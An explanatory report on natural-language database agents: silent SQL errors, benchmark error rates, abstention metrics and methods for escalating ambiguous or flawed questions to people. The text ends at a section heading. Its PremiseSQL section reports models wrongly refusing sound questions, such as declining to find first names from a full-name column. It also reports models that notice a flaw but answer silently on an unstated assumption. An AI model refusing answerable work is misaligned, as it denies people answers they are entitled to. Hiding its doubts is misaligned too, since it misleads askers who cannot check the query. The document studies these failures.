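# Escalating Uncertain Answers from Natural-Language Database Agents to People

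## How a database agent answers, and how a wrong answer goes unnoticed

A natural-language database agent is a language model that answers plain-language questions by writing and running database queries. When someone types "How many orders did we take in March?", the agent writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, runs it and reports the result in a sentence. The asker, the person who typed the question, often cannot read SQL, which is the main reason for having the agent. Large companies already rely on such systems. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) cites 1.2 million queries a month through Uber's QueryGPT and an internal agent at OpenAI that thousands of employees use to query 70,000 datasets.

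A database agent fails worst when its query runs without errors but returns a wrong figure. Nothing in the figure shows that it is wrong, and a user who cannot read the query has no other way to check it. Any system for escalating doubtful answers to a person must therefore identify them first.

### A small retail database

This example uses an invented retailer with three stores. Its schema (the list of tables and columns and the links between them) has three tables. The database holds seven orders, where a real one would hold millions.

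**stores**

| store_id | store_name | region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tacoma | Northwest |
| 2 | Spokane | Northwest |
| 3 | Phoenix | Southwest |

**customers**

| customer_id | name | region |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Ruiz | Northwest |
| 12 | Okafor | Northwest |
| 13 | Lindqvist | Southwest |

**orders**

| order_id | store_id | customer_id | order_date | ship_date | amount ($) | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
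| 501 | 2 | 12 | 2026-01-15 | 2026-01-17 | 110 | OK |
| 502 | 1 | 11 | 2026-02-27 | 2026-03-02 | 120 | OK |
| 503 | 1 | 12 | 2026-03-05 | 2026-03-06 | 200 | OK |
| 504 | 2 | 13 | 2026-03-12 | 2026-03-14 | 150 | OK |
| 505 | 1 | 11 | 2026-03-18 | 2026-03-20 | 80 | RTN |
| 506 | 3 | 12 | 2026-03-21 | 2026-03-23 | 170 | OK |
| 507 | 2 | 11 | 2026-03-30 | 2026-04-02 | 90 | OK |

Region means where the store is in the stores table and where the customer lives in the customers table. The status RTN marks a returned order.

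### From question to sentence

Suppose someone asks for the total value of orders placed at Northwest stores in March 2026. The question has only one reasonable interpretation.

The agent first has to match the words of the question to tables, columns and stored values, a step that researchers call schema linking. "Value" goes to the amount column, "placed in March 2026" to order_date, and "Northwest stores" to the value Northwest in the region column of stores. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, point out that one word can fit several columns: in a film database, "name" might mean the actor's or the director's. In the retail database "Northwest" fits two tables. Having settled the links, the agent writes the query:

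```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o
JOIN stores s ON o.store_id = s.store_id
WHERE s.region = 'Northwest'
  AND o.order_date >= '2026-03-01'
  AND o.order_date <  '2026-04-01';
```

The JOIN line attaches each store's row to its orders. The database adds up orders 503, 504, 505 and 507 and returns 520. The model then turns that number into a sentence: "Northwest stores took orders worth $520 in March 2026."

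Dave and colleagues write the translation from question to SQL, known as text-to-SQL, as a formula. For a question *q* and a schema *S*, the system returns

Q̂ = arg max<sub>Q</sub> Pr(Q | q, S),

the query with the highest probability given both. One candidate always has the highest probability, however low that probability is, so the formula always yields a query. The option of giving no answer has to come from somewhere else in the agent.

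*An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) describes an agent that follows these steps to answer questions about Chicago's public crime records. The simple version reads the table definitions, writes a query, runs it and summarises the first ten rows of the result. A fuller version first uses a keyword filter to reject questions that seem unrelated to the data. It also checks each query before running it by having the database plan the query without executing it. If the database reports an error, the message goes back to the model, which gets up to three attempts in all.

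### Silent errors

Either of two small mistakes in the retail query would change the total. The agent might filter on ship_date instead of order_date, or it might join orders to customers and select orders by people who live in the Northwest, wherever they shopped.

| Query | Orders it adds up | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Order date, region of the store (correct) | 503, 504, 505, 507 | $520 |
| Ship date, region of the store | 502, 503, 504, 505 | $550 |
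| Order date, region of the customer | 503, 505, 506, 507 | $540 |

All three queries run, and a regional manager who expected about $500 would accept any of the totals. A query that runs without an error message but returns a wrong answer is called a silent error.

If the agent had filtered on order_day, a column that does not exist, the database would have rejected the query and named the missing column. The asker would have received no figure, and the model could have used the error message to try again. *TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026) likewise distinguishes syntax errors, which the database engine rejects, from semantic errors, where the query runs but returns incorrect data; only a comparison with a known answer, or a person's check, exposes the second kind. In the Chicago study, 160 queries failed the first check, and the retry loop produced a later version of each that ran. Rao and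 colleagues did not record whether those later versions were also correct.

Real company data has problems that the schema doesn't show. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates businesses over time to reproduce them. In its examples, status code 4 in the till system means a voided order, but only a separate glossary defines it; a memo excludes staff-discounted sales from revenue; and an old snapshot of the transactions table sits beside the live one. An agent that sums every row, or uses the snapshot, gets a wrong total and no warning. Agents that saw only the schema failed on these tasks, and retrieving a single document raised accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points.

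Even when a query returns the correct result, the agent can miscopy it into the answer. One Chicago query returned 2,158,897 arrests, but the answer gave 2,158,806. Rao and colleagues looked at 849 answers that should have repeated a single large number, and only 47 percent did so exactly. Early runs copied the number correctly about a fifth of the time, but from a certain run onward every answer was exact. The researchers suspect a change on the provider's side but cannot confirm it. A few lines of code would catch this error by checking that every number in the answer occurs in the result.

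### Three harder questions, and four things the agent can do

The March question had a right answer that a good query would find, but three other questions to the same database are harder to deal with.

In mid-May 2026, a manager asks for total sales in the Northwest last quarter. The total is $750 for the last calendar quarter, January to March. If the retailer uses a financial quarter that runs from February to April, the total is $640. The question is ambiguous, meaning it has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different queries.

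A second manager asks for customer satisfaction by store. No column records it, so the question is unanswerable from the available data. An agent might still write a query that uses the share of returned orders as a stand-in and ranks Tacoma last, because one of its three orders was returned.

The third request is for a list of returned orders at the Tacoma store in March. The agent filters on the status "returned", gets no rows, and reports that there were no returns. But the table marks returns with the code RTN, so the filter missed order 505, which fits the request. A month without returns would have produced the same empty list.

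The agent can respond to each question in four ways. It can simply answer. It can answer with a stated assumption, such as "$750, taking last quarter as January to March." It can ask for clarification, in this case which quarter the asker meant. Or it can escalate by handing the case to a reviewer, usually a data analyst, who checks or completes it.

Abstention is any decision not to give an answer. Escalation is abstention followed by a handover, whereas a bare "I can't answer that" is abstention that leaves the asker with nothing. Clarification delays the answer, perhaps by one exchange. The keyword filter in the Chicago agent abstained without escalating, and in every run it rejected the same eight of 96 legitimate questions. Six of them began with "Which" and one was "What is the arrest rate for each crime category?" The filter's list of accepted phrases included "what are the" but not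 "which" or "what is the". The eighth question, "List all distinct location risk categories", contained none of the words the filter used to identify questions about the data.

### Measuring an agent that sometimes declines

Evaluating an agent that declines some questions takes more than an accuracy figure. Most of the measures start from a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that an answer is right. Here are ten invented answers with their scores and a reviewer's marks.

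| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Right? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Suppose the agent returns answers that score 0.75 or more and escalates the rest. Its **coverage**, the share of questions it answers itself, is 5 in 10, or 50 percent. Its **selective risk**, the share of those answers that are wrong, is 1 in 5, or 20 percent, because C is wrong. Answering everything would give full coverage and a risk of 40 percent. A threshold of 0.90 would reduce the risk to zero but send eight of the ten questions to the reviewer.

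**AUROC** measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79.

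**Calibration** is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers. The five highest scores average 0.88, and four of those five answers are right (0.80). The five lowest average 0.51, and two are right (0.40). The agent is somewhat overconfident in both halves. A score can rank answers well and still be useless as a probability. For example, halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.79, since the order stays the same, but would make the calibration much worse.

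### How often current agents are wrong

The Chicago study gives the clearest count of silent errors, because it separates them from queries that fail to execute. Rao and colleagues ran both versions of their agent on 96 questions over 8.6 million incident records, using four prompts and five runs of each combination. With a one-sentence prompt, about 32 of the simple agent's queries failed to execute in each run, and about five ran but returned a wrong result. Ten written rules on the database's conventions cut the failures to one per run, but between five and six queries still returned a wrong result. Across all eight combinations of agent and prompt, there were between 4.0 and 6.4 wrong results per run, around 5 percent of the questions. One query for districts with no homicides returned 23 districts, while the reference answer had 4.

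With the written rules in place, the fuller agent answered 88 of the 96 questions (91.7 percent), and about 5 percent of those answers were wrong. The simple agent attempted all 96, and about 6 percent of its queries that ran gave wrong answers. The keyword filter cannot be credited with the difference, because the simple agent's accuracy on the 88 questions the filter let through could be anywhere from 91.5 to 100 percent, a range that includes the fuller agent's 94.7 percent.

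The five percent figure may also be too favorable. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and tested only one model. A second language model judged whether results that differed from the reference were equivalent to it, and nobody audited those judgments. Without them, the simple agent's accuracy with its longest prompt drops from 91.5 to 83.5 percent.

Queries that run without an error but return a wrong answer are more common on larger, messier databases. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 113 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark built on databases as large and untidy as those companies use. The database accepted 96.24 percent of the queries, but only 61.95 percent were correct, so roughly a third ran and returned a wrong answer. Short hints drawn from earlier mistakes raised acceptance to 100 percent and correctness to 79.42 percent, but on the same questions that had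 supplied the hints. Correctness improved less on new questions. Some of the answers counted as wrong may reflect errors in the benchmark, since Ma and colleagues cite an audit that put the annotation error rate in Spider 2.0-Snow at 62.8 percent.

Ma and colleagues built their own test, the Data Agent Benchmark, after interviewing six enterprises that were building such agents. It has 104 questions over 17 datasets, and each question spans at least two databases. The researchers deliberately corrupted the data. For example, the same book appears as bid_123 in one table and bref_123 in another, or a publication date appears only in a paragraph of text. The main measure is pass@1, which EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark* page defines as the share of questions an agent gets right at the first attempt, averaged over repeated trials. GPT-5.5 reached 57 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52 and Claude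 Sonnet 4.6 48. Given five attempts at each question, the best agent got at least one right on 70 percent of them, but this is little help to someone who cannot tell which attempt was right.

Ma and colleagues attribute 57 percent of the runs that finished with a wrong answer to a sound plan badly carried out, 31 percent to a wrong plan and 11 percent to the wrong data. One agent searched for MALE with a text pattern that also matched FEMALE. A language model classified the errors, and when one of the researchers checked 30 of its labels, 20 matched exactly.

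Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, found a different pattern with a newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol beat o3, a model from early 2025, by more than 35 points on the Data Agent Benchmark. Execution errors declined from one generation to the next, and over 60 percent of the newer model's remaining failures came from misreading the task, choosing the wrong table or field, or mismatching keys. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable because they sort failures into different categories and both use a language model to do the sorting. Patel and colleagues also show that as models improve, execution errors become rarer and a larger share of the remaining failures produce a wrong answer with no error message.

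Overall scores have risen quickly. In *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension*, Torres and Mills (2026) report three scores on the benchmark's earlier, 54-question version: 55.51 percent for the reference agent on Claude Opus 4.6, 84.13 percent for their own agent on Claude Opus 5 without its special component, and 94.67 percent for their company's closed system. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated companies, the best agents match the reference on up to 94 percent of runs, ignoring differences in format. Other recent scores are lower. The best of six frontier models reached 66.34 percent on the benchmark in *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which uses mixed collections of databases, documents and media. In *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, Brown (2026) tested models for the database vendor ClickHouse with 201 questions on the firm's own data warehouse, and the top model, Claude Fable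 5.1, got 76.6 percent right. An agent's error rate evidently depends on the data at least as much as on the model, so a company can learn its own rate only by testing on its own tables.

The Data Agent Benchmark also leaves out the harder questions from the retail example. Ma and colleagues reworded any question that two readers understood differently until it had only one meaning, and every question has an answer in the data. A response is scored on whether it contains that answer, so an agent that declined a question would get zero, just as if it had answered wrongly.

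## Whether models notice a flawed question without help

The simplest way to stop an agent from answering a flawed question is to prompt the model to report any problems it finds. This needs no new component because the model already reads the question and the schema. The method's value depends on how many flawed questions the model catches and how many sound ones it wrongly rejects.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both in *PremiseSQL*. They took 1,800 questions from Spider 1.0 and BIRD, two widely used text-to-SQL benchmarks, and paired each with a flawed version. They count ambiguous and unanswerable questions as flawed, which would include the retail manager's requests for last quarter's sales and for customer satisfaction by store. The flaws fall into four categories: unclear wording, contradictions, missing information, and requests that SQL or the database cannot fulfill.

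For 1,600 of the pairs, a language model rewrote the sound question to contain exactly one flaw. Another model and then human reviewers rejected 85 percent of the rewrites. The other 200 pairs keep the original wording, but the researchers hid part of the schema.

Sixteen models answered all 3,600 questions under three prompts. The ordinary prompt asks for SQL and a reason, and lets the model leave the query empty. The warning prompt adds that the question "may contain errors" and asks the model to mark it valid or invalid. The assertion prompt tells the model that the question "is logically flawed and contains incorrect premises."

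That assertion is true only of the flawed questions, not the originals. A model that always follows it will reject every question and get a perfect detection score, so the score reflects compliance with the prompt as well as the ability to recognise a flaw. Only the results on the original questions can distinguish the two.

### What each prompt changed

The table gives the average for all 16 models and the results for six of them, in percent.

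| Model | Flaws detected: ordinary | Flaws detected: warning | Flaws detected: assertion | Originals judged valid: warning | Originals judged valid: assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 | 32 | 67 | 93 | 83 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 67 | 85 | 87 | 58 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 42 | 72 | 93 | 91 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27 | 71 | 92 | 99 | 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | 90 | 98 | 44 | 3 |
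| Qwen3.5-397B | 32 | 72 | 97 | 67 | under 1 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 15 | 59 | 96 | 78 | 36 |

With the ordinary prompt, even the best model missed half the flaws. Newer models detected more of them, with the rate rising from 26 percent for GPT-5.4 to 42 percent for GPT-6.1-Sol, and from 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 49 percent for Opus 5.5.

Models sometimes noticed a flaw in the question but wrote the query anyway. When asked "What are all the titles?" about a database in which both songs and albums have titles, Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the ambiguity and then returned both lists. GPT-5.4, asked how many serious allergies a patient had, noted that no column records severity and counted all of them. An agent that reports only the figure omits these remarks, so the asker gets an unflagged error instead of an answer with a stated assumption. Lin and colleagues give no credit for such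 remarks in their score for withholding the query, which averaged 0.18 out of 1.

The warning doubled average detection, but models differed widely in how many sound questions they wrongly rejected. With the warning, DeepSeek V3.2 caught 90 percent of the flaws but accepted fewer than half of the sound questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview caught 71 percent and accepted nearly every sound question. Some of the false rejections came from treating a small obstacle as fatal. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 refused to find the most common first name because the table stored full names in one column, although SQL can split them.

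Under the assertion, every model detected more flaws and wrote queries for fewer of the originals. Qwen3.5-397B wrote a query for only 0.4 percent of them. In one case it refused to count tweets posted on Wednesday because the schema did not show how the database spells the weekday. The prompt's wording may also have reduced the number of queries, since it asks the model to explain the problem and omits the instruction to write SQL. The share of originals judged valid is cleaner evidence, and it fell from 83 to 32 percent. Nobody would deploy this prompt, but a developer who keeps strengthening a warning to catch more flaws is moving towards it.

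The warning did not appear to make models hold back the sound questions they were about to get wrong, which would have justified some over-rejection. Among the queries that models wrote for sound questions, 72.2 percent returned the reference result under both the ordinary prompt and the warning. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a similar result in medicine. With an example of an unanswerable question added to the prompt, 13 models declined a total of 272 answerable questions that they had answered before. Their earlier answers to those questions had scored 0.70 on average for overlap with the reference, against 0.75 for the questions they went on answering, a gap that could be due to chance.

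### The flaws that models miss

Detection varied more between types of flaw than between most models. The examples below are invented for the retail database. The percentages are Lin and colleagues' averages across all models when the models were given the warning.

| Type of flaw | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Which March orders came in before February? | 97% |
| Conflict with the schema | List the email addresses of our Southwest customers. | 92% |
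| Beyond SQL | How much will Tacoma sell next March? | 90% |
| Needs outside knowledge | Which stores are in cities of over a million people? | 86% |
| Undefined concept | How many loyal customers do we have? | 76% |
| Missing condition | How many orders came in that day? | 61% |
| Missing part of the schema | Sales by store, with the stores table hidden | 59% |
| Ambiguity | Total sales in the Northwest last quarter | 24% |
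| Unclear intent | What is the situation with our Spokane customers? | 19% |

Models notice a flaw when something in the question visibly conflicts with something else, or when the request is plainly outside what a database does. An ambiguous question contains no such conflict. Each reading produces a query that runs, and the model picks one.

Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 failures and found that in 73 percent the model had filled the gap with its own assumption, such as taking "person with id 5" to mean an actor. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes failed abstention in general as answering a different question from the one the user asked. Stronger prompts changed the mix of failures. Unsupported assumptions fell from 81 percent of failures under the ordinary prompt to 31 percent under the assertion, while misreadings of the supplied data, such as treating a few sample rows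 as the whole table, rose from 1 to 58 percent.

### Earlier and later evidence from outside databases

This weakness also appears outside SQL. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as a request for a dog's drug dose that omitted the dog's weight. Larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but do not state this in their answers.

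Those tests used older models such as GPT-4o and o1, but later work has found the same problem in newer ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that small and medium-sized open reasoning models abstained less reliably than their non-reasoning counterparts and than people in a parallel experiment, even when the models were told that information might be missing. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests models on instructions to robots, more reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 abstain less. Ambiguity was again the hardest case, with six models abstaining on only 2.6 percent of instructions that could refer to several objects, compared with 41.3 percent of those that named a missing object.

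Not all of the newest models tend to answer too much. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, with "I abstain from answering" among the options. They then replaced the right answer with a wrong one and asked again. When the right answer was available, abstention ranged from 0 percent for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63 percent for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. The questions are obscure, so a model that does not know the answer has good reason to decline both times. Even so, frequent abstention does not show that an agent can recognize a flawed question.

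Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention without much loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were justified. But precision depends heavily on the share of questions that are unanswerable. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a sample of AbstentionBench in which 44.7 percent of questions are unanswerable, and half the questions in PremiseSQL are flawed by design.

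### How many alarms would be genuine

Suppose a company's agent runs on GPT-6.1-Sol with the warning prompt and receives 1,000 questions, 50 of which are flawed. It detects 71.7 percent of the flawed questions, catching about 36 and missing 14. It judges 90.6 percent of the 950 sound questions valid and wrongly flags the rest, about 89. The reviewer therefore receives about 125 cases, and only 29 percent of them contain a flaw.

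The same model looks much better or worse as the share of flawed questions changes:

| Flawed questions in 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 93 | 7% |
| 50 | 36 | 89 | 29% |
| 200 | 143 | 75 | 66% |
| 500 | 359 | 47 | 88% |

Nearly nine in ten alarms are correct when half the questions are flawed, as in the benchmark, but only three in ten are correct when 5 percent are flawed. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong has reason to start skimming. False alarms also make people with sound questions wait for answers the agent could have given immediately.

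Better detection alone would barely increase the share of alarms that are true. If the model caught all 50 flaws but raised as many false alarms as before, only 36 percent of its alarms would be true. Reducing false alarms would help far more. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with a slightly lower detection rate, would raise about 35 true alarms and 10 false ones.

The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as an alarm, because GPT-6.1-Sol sometimes marks a sound question invalid but writes the query anyway. If the agent escalates only when the model withholds the query, false alarms drop from 89 to about 43, while true alarms stay at around 35. Asking the model for a confidence figure instead of a verdict would let the company adjust the balance between false and true alarms, but the same arithmetic would apply at any setting.

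The 861 sound questions that pass the check can still get wrong answers, which a check on the question can't catch. At the Chicago agent's error rate of about 5 percent, they would produce about 43 wrong figures, three times as many as the missed flaws could.

### Artificial flaws and real questions

All these rates come from artificial flaws, which may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Reviewers kept only rewrites with a single clear defect and approved 200 of 4,280 attempts at an ambiguous question, whereas real questions can be vague in several ways at once. The annotators for *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) found machine-written questions wordier and less ambiguous than they would expect from real users. *EARS* (2026) adds that altered questions may not reflect a particular system's limits, which often determine whether it can answer a request. Some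 artificial flaws might also disappear in a conversation. For example, "that day" has no meaning in an isolated question but may be clear after an earlier message.

Some of the originals are flawed too. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8 percent of the examples in a subset of BIRD, the source of 807 of the 1,800 pairs. Many of these errors are in the reference query rather than the question, but ambiguous wording is one of the four kinds they counted. *MCI-SQL* (2026), a separate check of BIRD, also lists ambiguous questions among the faults it corrected. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be justified, and the figure of 89 may be somewhat too high.

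The 5 percent figure is not measured either. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025) cites studies of working text-to-SQL systems in which a large share of queries was ambiguous. If more questions were flawed, a larger share of the alarms would be true, but if most of the flaws are ambiguities, the model will miss most of them. At the average detection rate for ambiguity, 24 percent, it would flag 12 of 50 ambiguous questions.

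A company can estimate the share and mix of flawed questions by having an analyst label a random sample of logged questions, including those the agent answered without flagging a problem. A small sample leaves a wide margin of error. If 10 of 200 sampled questions are flawed, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 9 percent. At GPT-6.1-Sol's rates, between 19 and 43 percent of alarms would then be true.

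## Ambiguous questions: when to ask the asker

Models that only read a question miss most ambiguities, as the PremiseSQL results showed. An agent can do better by writing a query for each interpretation it can find and comparing what the queries return.

### Kinds of ambiguity

Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, call a question ambiguous if at least two different SQL queries answer it correctly, given the database and background knowledge such as a company glossary. Two queries count as different if they would return different results for some possible contents of the database. A question is unanswerable if no query answers it correctly.

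Because *K* is part of the definition, a question can be ambiguous at one company and clear at another. If the retailer's glossary defines its quarters as calendar quarters, "last quarter" has one meaning and the agent has no reason to ask. The agent should therefore search the documentation before asking anyone.

The kinds in this table come from Sullutrone and colleagues, and the examples from the invented retail database.

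| Kind | Question | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping column names | What is the date of order 502? | Order date or ship date |
| Several possible entities | How many Northwest orders did we take? | Region of the store or of the customer |
| Unclear scope | What was the largest order at all Northwest stores? | One order overall, or one for each store |
| Unclear attachment | List the customers and stores in the Northwest. | All customers, or only those in the Northwest |
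| Vague term | List recent orders. | Last week, last month or last quarter |
| Missing knowledge about the user | How much did my store sell in March? | One query for each store |
| Conflicting knowledge | What was our March revenue? (The glossary has two definitions.) | With or without returned orders |

The question about "my store" counts as ambiguous rather than unanswerable because the asker can supply the missing fact.

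Some questions are ambiguous about how to calculate the answer. "How many customers ordered in March?" gives five if the query counts rows in the orders table and three if it counts each customer once. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) found in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* that this kind of choice changes the answer to 156 questions in BIRD's development set, about one in ten. For one question about bank accounts, the reference query counts rows and returns 2,260, while counting each account once returns 55.

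### Comparing readings by their results

*Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the bank Capital One, turns the comparison into a procedure. A model first writes the most likely reading of the question. Given that reading in a second prompt, it looks for a different one that the wording also supports. This step repeats, with all previous readings ruled out, until the model finds no more or has five. The model then writes and runs a query for each reading, and readings with identical results merge into one. If at least two remain, the agent asks the asker which one they meant and shows how the results differ.

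In the earlier question about total Northwest sales last quarter, "quarter" could mean the calendar or financial quarter, and "sales" could include returned orders (gross) or exclude them (net). The four possible queries differ only in the date filter and in whether they exclude rows with the status RTN.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $750 | $670 |
| February to April | $640 | $560 |

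All four totals differ, and the highest is 34 percent above the lowest. The choice of quarter changes the total by $110 and the treatment of returns changes it by $80, so an agent that can ask only one question should ask about the quarter.

Yin and colleagues tested the procedure with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on *AMBROSIA* (2024), a benchmark that pairs ambiguous database questions with a reference query for each reading. It reproduced 82 percent of the reference results on average, compared with 70 percent for the same model given a single prompt to produce several readings. But it produced exactly the right set of results for only 49 percent of the 440 test questions. For 33 percent, it produced more results than the reference, and each extra result could lead to a needless question. Some extra results came from sensible readings, such as interpreting a venue that can "accommodate 500 people"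 as one with room for at least 500. The procedure also missed some readings. For a question about the experience a job required, it used the column for minimum years but not the one for preferred years. It took about 40 seconds per question, including 22 seconds to look for alternative readings.

Having the model answer the question several times and looking for disagreement would be simpler, but it can miss the ambiguity because the model may choose the same reading every time. If it picks the calendar quarter 95 percent of the time, five independent attempts have a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) of all picking it, and the asker would then see five matching totals. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that a small model, Qwen3 4B, kept returning to one reading.

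Larger models do much the same. Xu and colleagues drew five samples for each of 55 ambiguous requests from four models, and no model's samples contained both readings for more than 14 of the requests. When prompted for other readings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both in a single response for 34. The models could usually compute the reading they left out. In 72 to 94 percent of such cases in the full set of 204 requests, the same model got that reading right when the request spelled it out. Agreement between samples is therefore a poor test for ambiguity, though it may still help to predict other errors.

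Merging readings that give identical results avoids some needless questions, but the results may differ once the data changes. In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) describe three completed orders worth $100 in total and a pending order with no amount on record. Summing all the orders and summing only the completed ones both give $100, because SQL skips the missing value. Once someone enters $50 for the pending order, the totals are $150 and $100. In a test on 1,206 pairs of queries from another benchmark, 424 pairs returned the same result at first but different results after the researchers swapped two values in one column. This risk doesn't matter to a manager who wants one figure today, but anyone who saves the query for a monthly report should know which reading it uses.

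### Ambiguous questions and unstable agents

An agent's queries can return different totals because the question is ambiguous, or because the model settled on one reading and wrote a faulty query for it. Suppose "the quarter" could mean January to March or February to April, and the agent writes three queries for gross sales under each reading. If all three return $750 for January to March and all three return $640 for February to April, only the asker can choose between the totals. But if the January to March queries return $750, $770 and $660 because one used the customer's region and another used the ship date, someone has to check the queries, since asking which quarter was meant won't resolve the difference.

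In *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026) present CLUES, a method for distinguishing ambiguity in a question from instability in the model. They work at the drug company Bayer, where epidemiologists ask questions such as how many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis. "Over 18" could refer to a patient's age now or at diagnosis.

CLUES first has a model list several readings of the question in plain language. For each reading, the model writes several queries, runs them and states each result in a sentence, so three readings with three queries each give nine answers. A language model then rates the similarity of every pair of readings and every pair of answers from 0 to 1. The ratings for the readings form a matrix, *W<sub>II</sub>*, and those for the answers form *W<sub>RR</sub>*. A third matrix, *W<sub>IR</sub>*, records which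 answer came from which reading, with a 1 for each match and 0 elsewhere. *W<sub>RI</sub>* is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped.

The **ambiguity score**, *H<sub>I</sub>*, measures how far the readings differ in meaning. CLUES smooths *W<sub>II</sub>* so that similar readings blend together, scales the result into a matrix *ρ* whose diagonal adds up to 1, and computes its entropy:

H<sub>I</sub> = −Tr(ρ log ρ),

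where Tr is the sum of the diagonal. The score is near zero when all the readings mean the same thing and rises as they diverge.

The **instability score**, *H<sub>R|I</sub>*, should measure how much the answers still vary once the reading is fixed. The obvious method is to subtract the ambiguity score from the entropy of the whole system, but that gave impossible negative values in 37 to 60 percent of cases. CLUES subtracts matrices instead, with an operation called the Schur complement:

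S = W<sub>RR</sub> − W<sub>RI</sub>(W<sub>II</sub> + εI)<sup>−1</sup>W<sub>IR</sub>.

The first term holds the similarities between the answers. The second estimates how much of that similarity is due to the readings that produced the answers, and *S* is the remainder. *I* is the identity matrix, and *ε*, set to 0.001, keeps the inverse computable. Statisticians use the same operation on normally distributed data to find how some variables vary together when others are held fixed. CLUES removes any negative components from *S* and computes its entropy as before.

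Ziletti and D'Ambrosi split both scores at their medians to get four groups, which they call regimes. The last two columns show the results of their test under deployment conditions.

| Ambiguity | Instability | Action | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answer automatically | 8 of 542 | 1.5% |
| High | Low | Ask for clarification | 18 of 548 | 3.3% |
| Low | High | Review the query | 21 of 550 | 3.8% |
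| High | High | Clarify and review | 48 of 540 | 8.9% |

The group with high scores on both measures made up 25 percent of the cases and contained 48 of the 95 errors, or 51 percent. If a reviewer checked that group and corrected every error, the error rate among the other answers would be 2.9 percent instead of 4.4. The reviewer would find about one error in every 11 cases. Within this group, the scores ranked errors hardly better than chance, so the reviewer could not use them to check the worst cases first.

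These 2,180 cases came from only 109 questions about a US database of insurance claims. Five models answered each question in four set-ups, which varied whether the question was rewritten to be more precise and whether supporting material was retrieved. A few hard questions could therefore account for many of the 95 errors. The researchers also calculated the medians from the same cases in which they counted the errors, so a company that fixed its thresholds in advance might see a different concentration of errors.

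In three of four tests, the instability score predicted errors better than Kernel Language Entropy, an existing single score for variation among the answers.

| Test | AUROC, single score | AUROC, instability score |
|---|---|---|
| General questions (AmbigQA) | 0.550 | 0.627 |
| Questions dependent on time or place (SituatedQA) | 0.567 | 0.641 |
| Clinical SQL, readings prepared in advance | 0.600 | 0.762 |
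| Clinical SQL, deployment conditions | 0.687 | 0.648 |

Deployment conditions are the closest to real use, because the agent had to find the readings itself. Under those conditions the instability score was slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance. The large gain in the third test also depends on the amount of smoothing. The instability score led by 0.16 at the chosen setting, but with much lighter smoothing the single score rose to 0.742 and the lead shrank to 0.004.

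Results also varied by model. On the general questions, the instability score was close to guessing for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.533) and Qwen3 (0.506). On the clinical questions with prepared readings, it did worse than the single score in three of four runs with Gemini 3 Pro. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi think Gemini tended to make the same mistake each time, which looks like stability. CLUES is therefore useful less for finding more errors than for indicating whether the asker or a reviewer should handle a doubtful case.

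### Asking or stating an assumption

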